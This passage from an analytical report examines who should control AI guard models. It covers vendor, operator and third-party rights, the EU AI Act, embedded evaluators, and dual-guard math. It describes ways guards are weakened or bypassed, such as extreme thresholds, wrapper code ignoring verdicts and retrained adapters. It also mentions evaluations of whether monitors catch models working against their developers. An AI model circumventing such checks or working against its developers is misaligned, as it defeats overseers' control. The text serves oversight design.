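On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed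 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Remote updates as safeguard and threat

A vendor that can update a guard remotely can respond to new attacks and correct mistakes, but it can also disrupt the operator's system. Setting the guard's threshold to 0 would block everything, and setting it above 1 would let everything through. Adding a category to the guard's policy could block one kind of military task while the rest of the system worked normally. None of these changes alters the main model, so an operator that checked only that model's weights would miss them.

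A vendor that gives up remote access removes this danger but cannot see how the operator uses the model. If the Department had broken either of Anthropic's limits on a classified network, Anthropic might never have known.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vendor check how the customer uses the model? | No | Yes, through classifiers and cleared staff |
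| Can the vendor change the safeguards after deployment? | No | Yes |
| Can the vendor's safeguards block a request? | The monitor can't, but the model may refuse | Not stated |
| What must the customer trust? | The model as delivered | The model and every later update to the safeguards |
| What must the vendor trust? | The customer's promise to respect the limits | Its classifiers' ability to catch violations |

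The Department thus rejected Anthropic even though it seems to have had less technical power than the vendor whose arrangement the Department accepted. This suggests the Department objected mainly to Anthropic's terms and attitude. In a March filing quoted in Anthropic's brief, the government said it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted its contract term. The government could reply that a vendor which has agreed to all lawful uses has less reason to interfere. But that is a judgement about the vendor's intentions, and the government weakened it in a later filing by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed.

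As a middle course between these two arrangements, a vendor could prepare each update and let the operator test and install it. The Department already received new Claude models this way. Doing the same for a guard would prevent the vendor from changing it suddenly, but it would delay urgent repairs. If attackers were using a flaw in the guard to get 20 harmful requests a day past it, a ten-day review would let through 200 more. The operator could also keep postponing an update it disliked.

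The vendor still would not see how the operator used the system. Without sending any prompts, the operator could send the vendor attested evidence that the approved guard had run, or a count of flagged requests in each category. Neither would let the vendor interfere. But on a classified network, even a count could reveal something about an operation, and the Department would have to decide whether a private company may have that information.

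## Who should be allowed to change a guard

The rights that make up control of a guard can be divided among an operator, a vendor and an outside body, although each side in the military dispute argued as though one party had to control the whole AI system. How those rights are divided determines whether an operator can adapt a guard to its business without also being able to remove other people's protection.

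### Eight rights over a guard

The table shows who holds each right when the operator runs everything, when the vendor does, and in one possible split.

| Right | Operator-run | Vendor-run | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | Operator | Vendor | Operator holds the customized guard, vendor an unmodified one |
| Write the policy | Operator | Vendor | Vendor writes a minimum, operator adds rules |
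| Set the threshold | Operator | Vendor | Operator, within the vendor's limit |
| Train an adapter | Operator | Vendor | Operator |
| Approve a release | Operator | Vendor | Operator's safety staff and an outside reviewer |
| Sign it | Operator | Vendor | Both approvers |
| Read the logs | Operator | Vendor | Operator in full, reviewer in samples or counts |
| Order a rollback | Operator | Vendor | Any of the three |

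Few real systems match one column exactly. On Bedrock, for example, AWS holds the weights and updates the models, while the bank writes the policy and sets how strict each filter is.

The operator's developers usually also write the code that sends messages to the guard and reads its verdicts. Anyone who can change that code can make it ignore the guard, even without the right to change the guard itself. Dividing rights over the guard among different people therefore achieves little unless someone outside the product team can inspect the code or compare the number of verdicts with the number of answers.

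Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs, as a moderator does when releasing a wrongly blocked message. In the systemic layer, they look at overall performance and change the system, as an engineer does when retraining a guard. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts, for instance by ordering a rollback. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to assign these tasks explicitly, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A compliance officer who can read a guard's logs but can't order a rollback is in that position.

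### Operator control

An operator knows its own users and risks. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. A vendor is unlikely to cover either need well. An operator that runs its own guard can also keep private messages on its own machines, and it doesn't depend on a vendor's prices or updates. ROOST, an organisation for open safety tools, worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, argues that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

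Licences for open guard models mostly let operators change them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. Apache 2.0 requires a notice on changed files only when someone passes them on, so an operator that weakens a copy on its own server doesn't have to tell anyone. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have their makers' own licences, which ban certain harmful uses. Google's usage policy for ShieldGemma also forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters. It is unclear whether that covers an operator that loosens its own copy, and Google can't see what happens on the operator's servers.

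The main objection to letting operators change their own guards is that they are checking themselves. If the manager who wants fewer blocked conversations also supervises the people who approve the guard's settings, nobody with a different interest has to agree to a change. The people who would be harmed if the guard missed something have no say in the decision.

### Vendor control

A large vendor can put more expertise and money into a guard than most operators can. OpenAI often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns which risks occur in practice. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. A vendor that serves thousands of operators can also notice an attack on one and protect the rest, and all of the operators' users get the same minimum protection.

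But a vendor that controls the guard may retire a version operators rely on or refuse a change they need. If customers share the guard, one faulty update or successful attack can affect all of them at once. Vendor control also doesn't always separate the guard from the business it checks, since OpenAI, for example, runs both its own products and the guard that checks them.

The big cloud services let operators change some safety settings and keep control of the rest. Microsoft, for instance, has to approve any request to turn its filters off. Google lets developers using its Gemini models adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but they can't turn off its protection against content that endangers children.

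AWS leaves more to the customer. A company using Bedrock can write an access rule that rejects any model request that doesn't go through a particular guardrail. A central safety team can use the rule to stop other teams from skipping the guardrail. The rule doesn't restrain the company itself, because its own administrators can change it.

Microsoft's approval process allows exceptions without letting every operator grant its own. A police unit that studies threats, for instance, may need to process text that an ordinary filter would block. The quality of the process depends on how carefully Microsoft reviews each request, which outsiders have little way to judge.

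### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no rules specifically for guard models. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. A bank's ordinary customer chatbot is usually not high-risk. When a guard is part of a high-risk system, several of the Act's rules affect it indirectly.

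| Subject | Rule for high-risk systems | Gap for guards |
|---|---|---|
| Modification (Articles 3 and 25) | An operator that substantially modifies a system takes on the vendor's legal duties | Changes that the vendor's original assessment foresaw don't count |
| Operator's duties (Article 26) | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it | The instructions may hardly mention the guard |
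| Logging (Articles 12 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and the operator keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | No explicit duty to record a guard's verdicts or policy version |
| Tampering (Article 15) | The system resists unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | An operator that weakens its own guard isn't an unauthorised third party |

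The rule on modification gives vendors some influence over who is responsible. A change is substantial if the vendor's original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A vendor that assessed its system with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 has foreseen changes within that range. An operator that sets 0.9 could become responsible for the whole system if the looser guard stops the system from meeting the Act's requirements.

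The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies such a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training an adapter takes far less than that. A guard that only classifies text may not count as a general-purpose model at all.

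Gaube and colleagues note that Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk systems, so an operator can't meet that duty with a guard model alone. A guard can still help by selecting which outputs those people see. If someone weakens the guard, the people overseeing the system may see fewer of the outputs they should stop.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and no later than August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An operator should check which date applies to its system.

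### Third-party control

An independent body could approve changes to a guard. Unlike the operator, it would not lose sales when the guard blocks too much. It would need access to the guard, funding that gives the operator no influence over its findings, and someone to hold it accountable for its mistakes. No one seems to run guards this way yet, but in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which is a partial precedent.

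Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

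A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
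| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Possible redactions | Material in preset categories | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other terms for publication | Anthropic has no veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about internal-only models |
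| Are guards in scope? | Not singled out | Partly: would safeguards detect models that work against their developers? | No |

The closest thing to an audit of a guard is METR's work on OpenAI's monitors, AI systems that look for misbehaviour by other models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR recently stress-tested the monitors and has preliminarily agreed to assess them again. The published plans don't cover guards that operators have customized, and they give the evaluators only some of the rights in the first table. The evaluators can read certain records and publish findings, but they can't approve a release or order a rollback.

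NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access falls short of that. It can request more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. It can also take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings.

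METR's first results from Anthropic show how redactions can limit a published review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, a broader right than the one in its October announcement. METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

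Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published that disagreement, but the point about authority still holds. An operator that invites a reviewer to approve its guard could likewise dismiss the reviewer after the first refusal. Preventing that would require a law or a contract with the main model's vendor.

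Funding outside evaluators is another problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, though both use computing that the companies provide. Taking no payment helps keep them independent, but donors or governments then have to pay. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such evaluators.

METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, for a single company. A review of a bank's guard should be much quicker. But even if each review took one week, checking 1,000 operators annually would take about 20 full-time reviewers, and far more if a reviewer had to approve every change.

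Reviewers also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, because companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI and there are no settled ways to measure that risk. Claims about guards are easier to check. For example, an operator can claim that its guard misses at most 10% of a fixed set of fraud requests, and anyone with the guard and those requests can test the claim.

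monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose specific claims for evaluators to test, including whether a developer's monitors cover all its internal uses, whether they would detect a model that had gone rogue, and whether they can be trusted. The same questions would suit a customized guard. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which does this kind of evaluation, so he has an interest in the idea.

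A reviewer should test the whole system, including the code that reads the guard's verdict. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warned that testing a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes.

### Minimum rules

Under a split arrangement, a vendor could write a minimum policy F and let the operator add rules O but never remove any from F. Using V(P, x) for the set of rules in policy P that text x violates, as before,

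V(F ∪ O, x) = V(F, x) ∪ V(O, x)

An added rule can change the correct verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", but never the reverse. This holds only if every added rule is a prohibition, so the vendor has to forbid exceptions to F or approve each one.

The formula describes correct verdicts, but actual guards make mistakes. DynaGuard's accuracy fell when researchers merely reordered its policy, so adding rules could also make a guard worse at enforcing the minimum ones. It is safer to check the text against F and O separately and block it if either check flags it. The operator's rules then can't affect the minimum check, although the operator has to pay for two checks.

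Thresholds can work in the same way. If the vendor sets a maximum τ_max and the operator asks for τ_op, the software uses the lower of the two:

τ = min(τ_op, τ_max)

With a maximum of 0.5, an operator that asks for 0.3 gets 0.3, and one that asks for 0.7 gets 0.5.

A minimum policy limits the damage but doesn't ensure that a guard is good, because an operator that adds no rules can still let through whatever the minimum leaves out. A broader minimum would catch more but would also block more legitimate uses. A sexual health clinic, for example, couldn't work with a minimum that bans all explicit language. That is a good reason to limit the minimum to harms that hardly any operator has a legitimate reason to allow, such as content that endangers children, and to handle rare exceptions through an approval process like Microsoft's.

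Written minimum rules are also useless if the operator can retrain the guard to ignore them, so the check against those rules has to run on a guard that the operator can't alter.

### A second, unmodified guard

An operator can run its customized guard alongside an unmodified one and block any text that either flags. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of violating texts that both miss is

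m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each guard misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the rate is 1%. But guards that share base weights or training data may miss many of the same texts, and if they miss exactly the same ones (ρ = 1), the rate stays at 10%.

The next table gives the daily results for 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless messages. Each guard misses 10% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, and the correlation is the same for both kinds of error.

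| Set-up | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 100 | 2,000 |
| Two guards, unrelated errors | 10 | 3,960 |
| Two guards, correlation of 0.5 | 55 | 2,980 |
| Two guards, identical errors | 100 | 2,000 |

In the best case, the second guard prevents 90 misses a day but adds 1,960 false alarms. In the worst case, both guards would miss the same harmful messages but raise unrelated false alarms, so the operator would block 3,960 harmless messages without stopping any more harmful ones. An operator who wants fewer false alarms might instead block a message only when both guards flag it. If the guards' errors were unrelated, that would cut false alarms to 40 but let 190 harmful messages through, almost twice as many as one guard alone.

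Before paying for a second guard, an operator can test how often it misses the same violations as the first. If each guard misses 30 of 300 violating test items and their errors are independent, both should miss about 3 of the same items. If they miss 20 of the same items, the combined miss rate is 6.7%, and a guard with a different base model and training data might be a better choice.

The second guard helps protect integrity even if its errors are closely related to the first guard's, because the two together can't miss more than the better one does alone. If someone weakens the customized guard until it misses 60%, or everything, the combined miss rate is still at most 10%, as long as nobody outside the vendor can change or bypass the second guard. That 10% is measured against the second guard's own policy, so the limit doesn't apply to the operator's special rules.

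However, the second guard also undoes legitimate customization. If a programming site trained its guard to accept questions about killing a Python process, the original guard would block them again. The operator can avoid this by letting the second guard block only the most serious harms and record everything else it flags.

Reviewers can use those records to detect a weakened guard without blocking anyone. Assuming the same daily traffic and that the two guards' errors are unrelated, a customized guard that misses 10% of harmful messages lets through about 2,050 messages a day that the original flags, of which 90 are harmful. If its miss rate rises to 50%, it lets through about 2,410, of which 450 are harmful. A reviewer who reads 200 of these messages at random would find about 9 harmful ones at the lower miss rate and 37 at the higher one. The total alone would be a poor warning, because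 it rises by only 18%.

A vendor that hosts the second guard sees every message, which many hospitals and banks won't accept. The operator could instead run the guard on its own machines and give the vendor attested evidence that nobody has changed it.

### Separate people to propose and approve changes

Within one organisation, the simplest split is to have one person propose a change and another approve it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the people who oversee an AI system as possible targets for attackers, who might bribe, threaten or deceive them. In the paper's model of authority, managers can give the overseers instructions, while an outside advisory board provides guidelines.

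Reporting lines can weaken many approval rules. A bank may require two people to sign off on a looser threshold, but if both report to the product manager who wants it, the second signature adds little. The approver should report to someone else, such as the head of risk, and the product manager should have no say over the approver's pay or promotion.

Ditz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. Overseers need enough knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Someone who approves changes to a guard therefore needs the test results, a way to stop the release, protection from pressure, and a reason to care about harm to outsiders. A reviewer who gets 50 requests an hour may not have time to use their powers, even if they formally have all of them.

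Approval also causes delay, which matters most during an attack. The operator could let one person tighten the guard immediately but require two people to loosen it. However, an intruder with one stolen account could then set the threshold to 0 and block all traffic. To limit this risk, the guard could return to its last approved configuration if no second person approves an emergency change within a day.

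The operator also has to decide which changes count as tightening. Lowering a threshold counts, and so does adding a prohibition with its own check. A new adapter may make the guard stricter on fraud and looser on threats, so it should need two approvals even if its developer calls it an improvement.
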